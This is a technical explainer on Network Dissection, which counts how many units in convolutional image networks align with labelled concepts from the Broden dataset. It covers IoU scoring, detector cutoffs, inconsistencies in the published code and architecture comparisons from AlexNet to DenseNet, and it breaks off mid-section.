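# Counting concept-aligned units with Network Dissection to compare the interpretability of neural networks

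## Units, concepts and the Broden image set

Network Dissection measures how many units inside an image-recognition network correspond to things that people have words for, such as a lamp, a bicycle wheel or the colour red. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the method in 2017. Its main result for any one layer is the number of distinct visual concepts that at least one unit in the layer matches. Researchers use this number to compare whether one network design, or one way of training the same design, yields more units that a person could name than another.

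The networks are convolutional neural networks, the dominant tool for classifying photographs through most of the 2010s. Training adjusts millions of weights until the network's output agrees with the labels on its training images, but nobody decides in advance what the network's intermediate values should represent. Zhou, Bau and colleagues' conference slides for *Network Dissection* (2017) list error rates falling from 15.3% for AlexNet in 2012 to 4.4% for ResNet in 2016, while the networks grew from five convolutional layers to more than a hundred. Error rates alone don't let us compare what two such networks compute on the way to an answer.

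### Interpretability as alignment

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, define interpretability as alignment between single units and a set of human-labelled concepts. In an ideal layer, each unit would match exactly one concept. They call such a layer "disentangled" because its variables separate the factors that make up an image. They do not expect a real network to reach this ideal, and they count concept-aligned units to measure how close a layer comes.

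This definition of interpretability is much narrower than the everyday one. Bau and colleagues note that a concept often aligns with a combination of several units, but they do not measure such combinations, so the count may miss "dog" if a network spreads it over five units. The definition also leaves out circuits, the connections through which units in one layer drive units in the next. A unit could match lamps very well and still have no influence on whether the network classifies a photograph as a bedroom. The count is also separate from accuracy, since two layers that support equally good classification can differ widely in how many of their units match a concept. A high count therefore means that many concepts have a unit of their own, not necessarily that anyone can follow the network's reasoning.

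### One unit on one photograph

AlexNet takes a 227-by-227-pixel image, such as a scaled photograph of a bedroom with a lamp on the bedside table, and passes it through five convolutional layers in turn. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. The network slides each filter across the output of the layer below. At each position, it multiplies the values under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and sets the result to zero if it is negative. A filter together with its output is called a unit, a channel or, in some papers, a neuron. The grid of results, one for each position, is the unit's activation map for that photograph.

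AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 units, each producing a 13-by-13 map (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*). The layer therefore turns the bedroom photograph into 256 coarse maps of 169 values each. Bau, Zhou and colleagues' *Network Dissection* project page labels unit 13 of this layer "lamps" in an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. For the bedroom photograph, that unit's map should be high at the few positions over the lamp and low over the bed and walls.

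Each value in a map depends on only part of the photograph, the unit's receptive field. The sizes and spacing of the filters determine the field's theoretical width. In AlexNet, this width is 19 pixels after the first pooling step, which shrinks each map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. At pool5, the pooled version of conv5, it is 195 pixels, which is most of the image.

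The region that matters in practice is much smaller. Zhou and colleagues measured it by making about 5,000 copies of each image that activated a unit most, each with a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels covering a different spot. If the patch changed the activation a lot, the unit depended on the pixels it covered. They centred the resulting maps on the unit's peak and averaged them over images. At pool5, the measured width for the scene network was 72 pixels, with a spread of 20. This is roughly a third of the photograph's width, a plausible size for a lamp but too small for a bedroom.

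### From human labels to automatic ones

Zhou and colleagues found the lamp units in that same 2014 study, which relied on people to name them. They compared two AlexNet networks, one trained to classify objects and one trained to classify scenes. For each unit, they showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, the 60 images that activated it most, cut down to the region the unit responded to. The workers typed a name for the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. The study included three images that plainly did not belong, to catch careless work. A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted its theme, and about 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%.

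The scene network was trained without object labels, yet 141 of its 256 pool5 units detected objects, more than in the network trained on objects. Fifteen units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each a different kind of lamp. In a count of distinct concepts, those six lamp units count as one concept. Zhou and colleagues favoured the explanation that the network learned to detect objects because they distinguish one scene from another. The number of units for an object class correlated at 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which that object was the most informative one, and at only 0.54 with how often the object appeared in a database of annotated scenes.

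Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had already argued that single units are no more meaningful than random mixtures of units. If φ(x) is the list of activation values that a layer produces for an image x, then the activation of unit i is the inner product ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where eᵢ is a vector with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere. To inspect unit i, a researcher looks for the images that maximize this product. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random vector v, which gives a random weighted mixture of all the units, and looked for the images that maximize ⟨φ(x), v⟩. They tested a network for handwritten digits and AlexNet, and in both, the top images for a random mixture seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a single unit. They concluded that meaning resides in the space of activations as a whole.

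If that is right, the units are one arbitrary set of axes among many, and we would learn little about the network by counting the nameable ones. But the evidence was weak. Szegedy and colleagues judged short rows of top images by eye, and in a test set with only ten digit classes, the top images for almost any direction are likely to resemble each other. They acknowledged that such an analysis doesn't show how a direction behaves on the rest of the images. The 2014 study could not settle the question either, because its workers never saw a random mixture of units. Settling it required the same measurement on many units and many mixtures, which Bau and colleagues later made by rotating the layer.

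Human labelling was too expensive for work on that scale. With one worker per unit and 60 images for each of 256 units, one layer of AlexNet requires 15,360 judgements. The last layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048 units and would require 122,880. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer journal paper on the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) call human evaluation "not scalable" to networks of that size. MIT News' *Peering into neural networks* reported in June 2017 that the new study covered four types of network and more than 20 training tasks, and that the old method would have been prohibitively expensive for some of these networks, even one at a time. Free-text answers also made comparison harder, because the 2014 team had to map the workers' words onto database categories by hand.

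### Broden

To replace the workers, Bau and colleagues needed images in which people had already marked where each concept appears. They built Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, by merging five existing collections and adding colour labels. It has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. ADE20K supplies scenes with their objects and parts outlined. Pascal-Context adds more objects, and Pascal-Part adds parts of animals and things, such as legs. OpenSurfaces labels materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset covers patterns such as "chequered". Software assigned each pixel one of eleven common colour names, using a model of how people name colours.

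| Category | Classes | Source | Average images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE20K | 38 |
| Object | 584 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| Part | 234 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | 854 |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | Generated | 59,250 |

The class counts in the table add up to 1,376, which is 179 more than the stated total of 1,197, probably because some words occur in more than one category, for instance as both an object and a part. Bau, Zhou and colleagues' published code (2017) keeps one list of labels and assigns each label to the category in which it covers the most image area. The better figure to report for the size of the concept set is 1,197.

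To merge the collections, Bau and colleagues combined labels that share a synonym, so that every class corresponds to an English word, and dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top". They blocked 29 synonyms as too general, such as "machine" for "car". One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a black pixel labeled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. They kept only labels with at least 10 images.

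Ten images is a low minimum, and coverage is uneven. On average, a colour appears in about 94% of all the images, while a scene class has only 38 images. Objects, parts, materials and colours are labelled pixel by pixel, but a scene or texture label applies to the whole image, so a unit that responds to one striped patch is compared with a label covering the entire picture.

A fixed list makes networks comparable because every unit is scored against the same 1,197 candidate concepts. However, as Bau and colleagues note, a unit that responds reliably to something outside the list scores poorly, even if its theme would be obvious to a person. The mix of image sources may also favour some networks over others, since ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes, supplies all of the scene classes and some of the object and part classes.

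### The networks and their training images

Most published comparisons draw on five architectures. The first four listed below are in the 2017 conference paper, and Zhou and colleagues added DenseNet-161 in the journal version. The unit counts, except AlexNet's, come from the architectures' standard definitions.

| Network | Depth | Design | End of the convolutional part | Units there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
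| AlexNet | 8 layers, 5 of them convolutional | Plain stack | conv5 | 256 |
| VGG-16 | 16 layers, 13 of them convolutional | Plain stack with small filters throughout | conv5_3 | 512 |
| GoogLeNet | 22 layers | Blocks that apply filters of several sizes side by side | inception_5b | 1,024 |
| ResNet-152 | 152 layers | Shortcuts that add a block's input to its output | res5c | 2,048 |
| DenseNet-161 | 161 layers | Each layer in a block receives the outputs of all earlier ones in it | Final dense block | 2,208 |

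Bau and colleagues compare networks at what they call the last convolutional layer. The phrase is slightly loose, because in their code this layer is the joined output of a whole block for GoogLeNet and the sum that closes a block for ResNet. A replication has to take activations from the same point in each network. The layers' widths differ by a factor of more than eight, which matters for any raw count. In their 2017 paper, they credit each unit with only its best-matching concept, so AlexNet's conv5 cannot score above 256 whatever it has learned, whereas ResNet-152 has more units than Broden has concepts.

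The comparisons repeatedly use networks trained on ImageNet or Places. ImageNet centres on objects and has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Places centres on scenes such as kitchens, living rooms and coasts. It has two versions, Places205, with 2.4 million images in 205 categories, and Places365, with 1.6 million images in 365 categories. AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet are compared in versions trained on all three sets. ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 appear only in versions trained on ImageNet and Places365, so a ranking of all five designs can use only those two sets.

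AlexNet and VGG-16 also come in a "Hybrid" version. Bau and colleagues describe it as trained on ImageNet and Places365 together, but the Hybrid AlexNet file in their code has "imagenetplaces205" in its name, which suggests the older Places205 set. The two Hybrid networks may therefore have been trained on different images.

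## How a layer is scored and its detectors counted

Network Dissection scores a unit by treating it as a segmentation program, which marks the pixels belonging to a given thing, such as a lamp. Bau and colleagues run every Broden image through the network once, mark the region where the unit responds most strongly, and measure how well that region overlaps with the pixels labelled "lamp". They make this comparison for every unit and every concept. The method needs no further training or gradients, so it works on any convolutional network a researcher can run. Their published code takes about 40 minutes to run on AlexNet's conv5.

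### From activation map to active region

Write Aₖ(x) for the activation map of unit k on image x. In AlexNet's conv5 the map has 169 positions, so over Broden's 63,305 images each unit produces about 10.7 million values. The activation threshold Tₖ is the value that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of these positions:

P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005

Here aₖ is the unit's activation at a position drawn at random from all the maps. For a conv5 unit, about 53,500 positions lie above the threshold. They may be concentrated in a few hundred images or spread over many thousands.

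Each unit has its own threshold because activations differ in scale from unit to unit. If one unit rarely exceeds 2 and another often reaches 50, a single threshold for the whole layer would leave the first inactive or make the second active almost everywhere. With separate thresholds, both units mark about the same number of pixels, so the score does not measure how strongly a unit responds.

The fixed share also means that a unit that detects a rare object has to be active on other things. If an object appears in 491 images, the Broden average, and fills a tenth of each, it covers about 0.08% of all pixels, while the unit is active on 0.5%. Even a unit that marked every pixel of the object would have about 84% of its active region elsewhere. This is one reason good units' scores look low.

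A 13-by-13 map is too coarse to compare with labels that people drew pixel by pixel, so Bau and colleagues enlarge it to the size of the label mask. They use bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest map values, and place each map value at the centre of the corresponding receptive field. Zhou and colleagues point out that a unit may respond to something off-centre in its receptive field, which would shift the enlarged map out of place by a few pixels.

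The result is an enlarged map Sₖ(x). The last step converts it into a binary mask Mₖ(x) of the unit's active pixels, which are those where Sₖ(x) ≥ Tₖ.

Two details matter when reimplementing this procedure. First, the threshold comes from the coarse map but applies to the enlarged one, so the share of active pixels is approximately, not exactly, 0.5%. After enlargement, a position that barely exceeds the threshold and has lower neighbours covers only a small dot, while a very high one also raises the pixels around it above the threshold. Second, the papers define the mask with "≥", but the published code uses ">". The difference is large for a unit that is zero at more than 99.5% of positions, because its threshold is then zero. With "≥", every pixel in the dataset counts as active, whereas with ">" only the pixels with a positive value do.

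### Overlap with a concept

Let L_c(x) be the set of pixels in image x that carry the label c. The score of unit k for concept c is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The numerator counts pixels that are both active and labelled, and the denominator counts pixels that are active, labelled or both. A score of 1 means that the two regions coincide, and 0 means that they do not overlap. The code computes the union by adding the counts of active and labelled pixels and subtracting the overlap.

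Here is a made-up example with one unit, the concept "lamp" and three photographs:

| Photograph | Lamp pixels | Active pixels | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom, lamp on the table | 400 | 250 | 120 |
| Hotel room, lamp in the corner | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Street without lamps | 0 | 220 | 0 |
| Sum | 650 | 470 | 120 |

The union is 650 + 470 − 120 = 1,000 pixels, so the IoU is 120 / 1,000 = 0.12. The unit completely misses the lamp in the hotel room, which adds 250 pixels to the union, and its response to something in the street adds another 220.

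Bau and colleagues sum the intersections and the unions over all the photographs before dividing. Computing an IoU for each photograph instead would give 0.23, 0 and 0, which average about 0.08. Because the sums come first, a lamp that fills half an image affects the score far more than a small one in the background.

Suppose a fourth image is a close-up of woven cloth from the texture collection, and the unit is active on 250 of its pixels. Nobody labelled objects in the texture collection, so we can't know whether those pixels show part of a lamp. Counting them would lower the IoU to 120 / 1,250 = 0.096. Bau and colleagues avoid this by summing only over images with at least one label in the same category as the concept. They therefore exclude the cloth image when testing the unit against objects, but include it when testing against textures.

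In an image with object labels, every active pixel without the right label counts against the unit, including pixels that nobody labelled. According to a comment in the code, ignoring unlabelled pixels instead "does not work that well". For each image, the code keeps at most the 2,048 largest overlaps between units and labels. In a layer with thousands of units, an image with many labels could exceed that limit and lose its smallest overlaps, so the limit is worth checking when testing such a layer.

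The example lamp unit in Bau and colleagues' slides has an IoU of 0.12, the same as the made-up unit above. Only 26% of the made-up unit's active pixels lie on a lamp, and they cover only 18% of the lamp pixels. But 0.12 is an ordinary score for a unit that the group chose to display. Their project page shows 30 units, picked from three networks as matches for houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes, with IoUs ranging from 0.058 to 0.293.

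### From scores to detectors

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector of a concept if its IoU with that concept exceeds 0.04. Many units exceed this threshold for several concepts, as when a unit for "grass" also does so for "field" or "green". In that case they keep only the concept with the highest IoU, so each unit has at most one label.

Neither the conference paper nor the journal paper gives a reason for choosing 0.04, which is a lenient threshold. If the active region and the labelled region are equally large, an overlap of 7.7% of either one is enough to reach it, and the other 92% of the active pixels can fall outside the labelled region. The score does not measure whether people agree with the resulting labels.

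Near the cutoff, small differences in IoU decide whether a unit counts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a set of slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, presents a tree unit and a head unit as interpretable units of a network trained to colour grey photographs. Their IoUs are 0.039 and 0.038, just too low for either to be counted. All units above the cutoff count equally, so a unit with an IoU of 0.05 adds as much as one with an IoU of 0.29.

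The published code uses two rules for assigning labels. The report page for each layer gives every unit one label, as in the papers. The script that prepares the comparison plots goes through the six categories separately and counts a unit in every category where its best concept passes the threshold. A unit that scores 0.10 on "grass" and 0.06 on "green" is one grass detector under the first rule, but under the second it is both an object detector and a colour detector and can add two concepts to the total. AlexNet's limit of 256 unique concepts in conv5 therefore holds only under the first rule. The published bar charts probably come from the plotting script, in which case they don't quite follow the definition in the text.

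### Detector units, unique detectors and detector ratio

Once every unit has a label or none, there are three ways to summarize the layer, and papers often mix them up:

- The number of detector units is the number of units whose best IoU exceeds the cutoff.
- The number of unique detectors is the number of distinct concepts among their labels. This is the headline measure.
- The detector ratio is the number of unique detectors divided by the number of units in the layer.

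In conv5 of an AlexNet trained on the 365 Places categories, Bau and colleagues count 81 object detectors among the 256 units. These detectors cover only 40 distinct objects, because some units share a label. Units 144 and 200 both detect mountains, for example, with IoUs of 0.13 and 0.11. So 81 / 256 = 32% of the units are object detectors, but the detector ratio for objects is 40 / 256 = 16%. Both percentages leave out textures, colours and the other categories, so neither is the layer's total. The count of 81 probably includes units that match a texture or colour even better than their object, because the slide's heading matches the one in the script that counts each category separately.

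*Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a 2017 workshop paper by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, gives both counts for objects for the same layer type and for ResNet. The percentages in the table are calculated from these counts, assuming the ResNet is ResNet-152 with 2,048 units in its last block.

| Network and training images | Object detector units | Share of units | Unique object detectors | Detector ratio |
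|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Places | 81 | 31.6% | 40 | 15.6% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 49 | 19.1% | 21 | 8.2% |
| ResNet, Places | 774 | 37.8% | 84 | 4.1% |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 858 | 41.9% | 75 | 3.7% |

Which network scores higher depends on the measure. The ResNet trained on ImageNet has more detector units than the one trained on Places (858 to 774) but fewer unique detectors (75 to 84). The ResNet trained on Places has almost ten times as many detector units as AlexNet trained on Places and about twice as many unique detectors, but its detector ratio is only about a quarter as high. A claim such as "ResNet has more interpretable units" can therefore be true, exaggerated or false, depending on the measure used.

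Duplicates explain most of this. The ImageNet ResNet has an average of 11 units for each object it detects, and Zhou and colleagues report that dogs have the most detectors in the ImageNet networks. In the journal paper, they find that the number of ResNet-152 units for an object has a correlation of only 0.08 with how well those units match it, as measured by their average IoU.

The two counts can also change at different rates within one layer. MIT CSAIL's *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* is a report page for AlexNet's conv5 early in training, when ten of the 88 detectors were for grass. MIT CSAIL's *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* describes the same layer later, when six detectors were for grass. The number of detector units rose by 16%, while the number of unique detectors more than doubled. Some units had changed label, such as unit 2, which went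 from grass to trees. MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* shows that both counts had fallen by three after 2.4 million training iterations.

MIT CSAIL's *166/384 units covering 20 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a report on a conv4 layer, is a more lopsided case. In that layer, 43% of the units are detectors, a larger share than in any of the conv5 reports, but they cover only 20 concepts, and at least 18 of them detect grass.

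Zhou and colleagues prefer to count unique detectors because that number better reflects the diversity and coverage of a layer's concepts. They also plot the detector ratio, since a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept.

Two names in the published code are also confusing. The variable "ratio_detectors" holds detector units divided by all units, which is not the ratio in the journal paper. The same script saves an overall total of "unique" detectors that actually counts detector units, including duplicates. This saved total is too high, but the plots are unaffected because the plotting script skips that column and sums the categories again.

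### What the cutoffs let through

This part uses the formula to work out what a 0.5% active share and a 0.04 cutoff imply together. The papers do not include this arithmetic, so the results are not published findings. Let a be the share of pixels on which a unit is active and c the share that a concept covers, both measured over the images that count for that concept.

If the unit has nothing to do with the concept, the expected overlap is a × c, and the IoU is about

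ac / (a + c − ac)

Chance overlap is always smaller than both a and c, so with a = 0.005 it stays below 0.005, an eighth of the cutoff, however large the concept is. For a concept that also covers 0.5% of pixels, it is about 0.0025.

That margin means a detector of a common concept is unlikely to be a coincidence. The margin is smaller for rare concepts, because each unit gets the highest of 1,197 scores, and a few chance overlaps can greatly raise the score for a label with only ten images. Units can also overlap with concepts for reasons other than meaning. For example, a unit that responds to anything bright near the top of a picture would overlap with "sky" far more than chance predicts.

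The cutoffs also limit the size of the concepts that a unit can match. For a large concept, IoU is highest when the active region lies entirely inside the concept, which gives a / c. This exceeds 0.04 only if c is below a / 0.04, which is 12.5% when a = 0.005. For a small concept, IoU is highest when the active region contains the whole concept, which gives c / a, so c must be above 0.04 × a, or 0.02%. A concept outside this range can't have a detector, even if a unit responds only to that concept.

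| Active share | Smallest concept that can pass | Largest concept that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.01% | 6.25% |
| 0.5% | 0.02% | 12.5% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 25% |
| 4% | 0.16% | 100% |

The upper limit on IoU affects colours most. The eleven colour names divide up all the pixels, so an average colour covers 1/11 of them, or 9.1%. The best possible IoU for such a colour is 0.005 / 0.091 = 0.055. If a colour covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, a unit can't count as a detector of it, even if the unit responds only to that colour.

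The same limit lowers the scores of units that are more specific than Broden's labels. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit for the legs of wooden stools. Its active pixels may all lie on chairs, but they cover so little of the dataset's total chair area that its IoU for "chair" stays low, much like that of an imprecise unit.

At the lower end, 0.02% is about 10 pixels per image in a 227-by-227 photograph, averaged over all the images that count. An object of 32 by 32 pixels reaches that average only if it appears in about 1% of them. If 30,000 images had object labels, an object that appeared in only ten would have to fill 60% of each one before any unit active on 0.5% of pixels could pass. Some of the 1,197 concepts probably cover too few pixels for any unit to pass as their detector.

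All these limits assume that the unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels used to compute the score, which often isn't exactly true. The threshold makes a unit active on 0.5% of pixels across all of Broden, but texture scores use only images with texture labels. A unit that responds to patterns will be active on more than 0.5% of the pixels in those images.

For example, one DenseNet unit in Bau and colleagues' slides is labeled with the texture "cobwebbed" and has an IoU of 0.327. There are 47 whole-image texture labels, so the average texture covers at least 1/47, or 2.1%, of the texture pixels. A unit active on 0.5% of those pixels could reach an IoU of at most about 0.24 for such a texture. If "cobwebbed" is about as common as the average texture, the unit must be active on at least 0.7% of the texture pixels. A unit active only on texture images, which make up at most about a tenth of Broden,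 would be active on about 5% or more of the texture pixels.

For every unit, the code writes a results file with the number of active, labelled and overlapping pixels for the best concept in each category. The real share, a, is the number of active pixels divided by the total number of pixels in that category's images, and the limits can be calculated from a.

### Units that respond to several things

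A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. One label per unit hides this, and the low cutoff means that even a very mixed unit can have a label. Suppose that a unit's active region splits evenly among m concepts, each of which covers as many pixels as the whole active region, and that the concepts do not overlap. If the active region has A pixels, the overlap with each concept is A/m and the union is 2A − A/m, so

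IoU = (A/m) / (2A − A/m) = 1 / (2m − 1)

A unit that responds to one concept would score an IoU of 1 here, and a unit that responds to two would score 0.33 on each. With 12 concepts the IoU is 1/23 = 0.043, which still passes. With 13 it is exactly 0.04, which fails in the papers, where the IoU must be above 0.04, but passes on the report pages, where it must be at least 0.04.

A unit with less than a tenth of its active pixels on lamps can be counted as a lamp detector, and the count doesn't distinguish it from a unit that responds only to lamps. How many concepts a unit can mix and still pass the threshold depends on their size. Suppose its active pixels are divided equally among m concepts. If each concept is so small that the unit covers it completely, the IoU is 1/m and mixtures of up to 24 concepts pass. If each concept is five times as large as the active region, the IoU is 1 / (6m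 − 1) and only mixtures of up to four pass.

A score of 0.04 can come from a 12-way mixture or from a clean unit for something more specific than the label, like the stool legs above, so this doesn't necessarily mean that most detectors are mixtures. IoU alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because pixels that don't match lower the score in both. Inspecting the images on which the unit is active, or the scores of its second and third concepts, can help tell them apart.

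### Other values for the two cutoffs

Zhou and colleagues varied the activation share, τ, from 0.0025 to 0.04 and looked at the labels of the 256 units in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places205. Below 0.005 they found fewer objects, because the small active regions missed some of them. At larger values, more and more units received labels for colours, textures and large regions instead of specific things.

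They also followed two individual units across these values. At 0.005, one unit best matches paintings and the other best matches horses, but at loose values both best match the colour brown. Both results are accurate. The second unit, for example, responds most strongly to horses and moderately to brown things in general.

The size limits explain much of this pattern. If brown covers 10% of pixels, its maximum IoU is 0.05 when the active share is 0.5% and 0.4 when the share is 4%. For a horse concept that covers 0.5% of pixels, the maximum falls from 1 to 0.125. The activation share therefore partly determines which kinds of concept can score highest. Zhou and colleagues chose 0.005 because it brings out specific concepts. That is a sensible goal, but a low number of colour detectors in a layer partly results from this setting.

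This test covers the labels in one layer of one network. Zhou and colleagues compare networks only at an activation share of 0.005. A network with many colour and texture units could rank higher at a larger share.

The Network Dissection paper states that changing the IoU cutoff changes the number of detectors in every network but not the order of the networks. This is plausible when the gaps are as large as 40 against 84. But the paper doesn't list the other cutoffs tried or give counts for them, so the claim offers little support for ranking two networks that differ by only a few concepts.

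The results file contains the best IoU in each category for every unit, so recounting detectors at an IoU threshold of 0.03 or 0.06 takes seconds and doesn't require another pass through the network. Changing the activation share takes longer because the code has to rebuild all the masks and overlaps.

Later work sometimes changes the original values. Some of it uses an IoU cutoff of 0.05, which narrows the range of detectable concepts to those covering between 0.025% and 10% of pixels. With that cutoff, a unit that responds to an even mixture of concepts can pass with up to 10 of them, instead of 12. The script *dissect_all.sh*, from Bau's later code, keeps the 0.04 cutoff but sets the active share to 1% and uses a segmentation model in place of Broden's labels. Counts made with such settings are not comparable with those from 2017, even for the same network.

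Settings can also change by accident. The main scripts in the original code set the share to 0.005 and the cutoff to 0.04, but the file that computes the overlaps has a default share of 0.01, and the file that draws the graphs has a default cutoff of 0.05. Someone who runs the files one at a time and forgets to set these options gets different counts without warning. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, the MIT group's faster version of the code, also gives slightly different results because it enlarges the maps with a different function.

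### Settings to report

A published count is reproducible only if the reader knows the following settings, besides the network, the layer and the concept set.

| Setting | Original value | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| Active share | Top 0.5% of map positions, over the whole probe dataset | 1% in *dissect_all.sh* |
| Input size | 227 × 227 for AlexNet, 224 × 224 for the others | Depends on the network |
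| Enlargement of the maps | Bilinear, centred on receptive fields | Faster function in *NetDissect Lite* |
| Images in the sums | Only those with a label in the concept's category | All images |
| IoU cutoff | Above 0.04 | At least 0.04 on the report pages, 0.05 in some later work |
| Labels per unit | Best concept only | Best concept in each category, in the script for the plots |
| Categories in the total | All six | Objects only, as in the count of 40 for AlexNet |
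| Figure reported | Unique detectors | Detector units, or either number divided by all units |

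## Comparing architectures from AlexNet to DenseNet

Bau and colleagues rank ResNet first by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The journal version by Zhou and colleagues adds DenseNet between ResNet and VGG. Each paper gives a single order for networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, and neither mentions an exception.

This order differs slightly from the order of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues' slides list error rates of 8.5% for VGG and 7.8% for GoogLeNet, so GoogLeNet classifies slightly better but has fewer unique detectors.

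The papers show the totals as bars, without printed values. The only printed counts that compare designs are the object counts in the previous section: 40 unique object detectors for AlexNet and 84 for ResNet when trained on Places, and 21 and 75 when trained on ImageNet. The papers rank the other three networks in the text but don't give the size of the gaps. Bau and colleagues' project page lists a dissection report for every network in the ranking. The AlexNet reports give the total in their headings, so these pages are a better source for totals than the bar charts.

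### The ranking by detector ratio

If we divide each count by the number of units in the layer, VGG comes first. Zhou and colleagues report this reversal but keep unique detectors as their measure, for the sake of diversity and coverage. That makes sense for measuring how many different concepts a network has units for, since duplicate units don't add to the count. But the measure is less suited to deciding which architecture is better at producing interpretable units, because it favors wide layers. Zhou and colleagues list this as a possible bias, writing that the measure "might favor large networks".

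The detector ratio has the opposite bias. Broden has 1,197 concepts, so the ratio can't exceed 1,197 / 2,048 = 0.58 for a layer of 2,048 units, or 0.54 for DenseNet-161, which has 2,208 units. The three narrower networks could in principle reach 1.

Broden has 584 object classes, so ResNet's ratio for objects could be as high as 0.29, but the actual value is only 0.04, mainly because so many of its units are duplicates.

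Some pairs of architectures rank in the same order under both measures. VGG has more unique detectors than GoogLeNet despite having half as many units, and ResNet has more than DenseNet despite having 160 fewer units, so a larger number of units can't explain either result.

VGG also scores higher than AlexNet on both the number of unique detectors and the ratio of unique detectors to units. Its layer is twice as wide, so the higher ratio means that it has more than twice as many unique detectors. ResNet and DenseNet have even more than VGG, so they also have over twice AlexNet's number. The object counts fit this, with ResNet at 2.1 times AlexNet on Places and 3.6 times on ImageNet. However, VGG has a higher ratio than ResNet and DenseNet, so its rank relative to them depends on the measure.

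### Widening AlexNet

Bau and colleagues tested the effect of width by modifying AlexNet. They removed the fully connected layers and tripled conv5 from 256 to 768 units. They then averaged each unit's activation map into one number (global average pooling) and connected the 768 averages directly to the scene classes. After training on Places365, this network's accuracy was 0.5% lower than the standard AlexNet's, but it had many more detector units and unique detectors.

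For the journal version, Zhou and colleagues also tripled the number of units in conv2, conv3 and conv4. Accuracy was now about 0.5% higher than the standard network's, and the number of unique detectors rose across the convolutional layers. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of unique concepts. Both papers suggest this may be because AlexNet cannot separate more concepts or because more concepts do not help it classify scenes.

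In the experiment, a wider AlexNet gained many detectors at nearly the same accuracy, so width probably explains some of ResNet's lead over AlexNet. But the gain levelled off well before 2,048 units. If width explained the whole lead, an AlexNet with 2,048 units in conv5 should match the equally wide ResNet-152. Bau and colleagues trained such an AlexNet, but neither paper compares its detector count with ResNet's, which would be the most direct test of what ResNet's design adds.

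The first step of the experiment also changed the architecture, not only the width. The standard AlexNet has fully connected layers, while the 768-unit version has global average pooling, and the papers do not include a 256-unit AlexNet with pooling. With pooling, each conv5 unit contributes directly to the class scores, which might also lead units to specialize in objects. The larger versions presumably share the pooling design, so the levelling off after 768 units is better evidence about the effect of width than the initial rise.

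### Correcting for width by sampling

Ecologists have a similar problem when they compare the number of species in two places. A survey of 2,000 insects will usually find more species than a survey of 250, even if the two places are equally diverse. The standard correction, called rarefaction, estimates how many species the larger survey would have found with only 250 insects. The same calculation works with units in place of insects and concepts in place of species. Neither Network Dissection paper applies it, though it requires only a list of unit labels.

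Suppose a layer has N units, and n_c of them have the label c. Draw n units at random, without putting any back. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(N, n) possible draws, and C(N − n_c, n) of them contain no unit for concept c. The probability that the draw contains at least one is therefore 1 − C(N − n_c, n) / C(N, n). Adding these probabilities over all concepts gives the expected number of distinct concepts in the draw:

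E(n) = Σ_c [1 − C(N − n_c, n) / C(N, n)]

N includes the units without a label because they can be drawn too. The natural choice for n is the width of the narrowest layer compared.

As an invented example, take a layer of 2,048 units with 150 unique detectors, where each concept has four units. To compare it with AlexNet's conv5, draw 256 units. The probability of missing all four units for a given concept is

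(1,792 × 1,791 × 1,790 × 1,789) / (2,048 × 2,047 × 2,046 × 2,045) ≈ 0.586

Each concept therefore has a probability of 0.414 of appearing, and the expected number is 150 × 0.414, or about 62.

Suppose a 256-unit layer has 70 unique detectors and a wider layer has 150. The wider layer has the higher raw count, but the narrow layer has the higher detector ratio, 0.27 to 0.07. In equal samples of 256 units, the narrow layer has more unique detectors, 70 to 62, a much smaller difference than either published measure would show.

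The result depends heavily on how many duplicates the wide layer has. In every row below, the layer has 2,048 units and 150 unique detectors, so its raw count and detector ratio never change.

| Units per concept | Units with a label | Expected concepts among 256 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 19 |
| 2 | 300 | 35 |
| 4 | 600 | 62 |
| 8 | 1,200 | 99 |
| 13 | 1,950 | 124 |

The first row is the detector ratio multiplied by 256. Comparing layers by detector ratio therefore assumes that only one unit detects each concept, while comparing them by raw count assumes that so many units detect each concept that a smaller sample of units would still include every concept. Real layers fall between these two extremes.

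For three pairs of networks, the published orders are enough to tell how the correction would come out:

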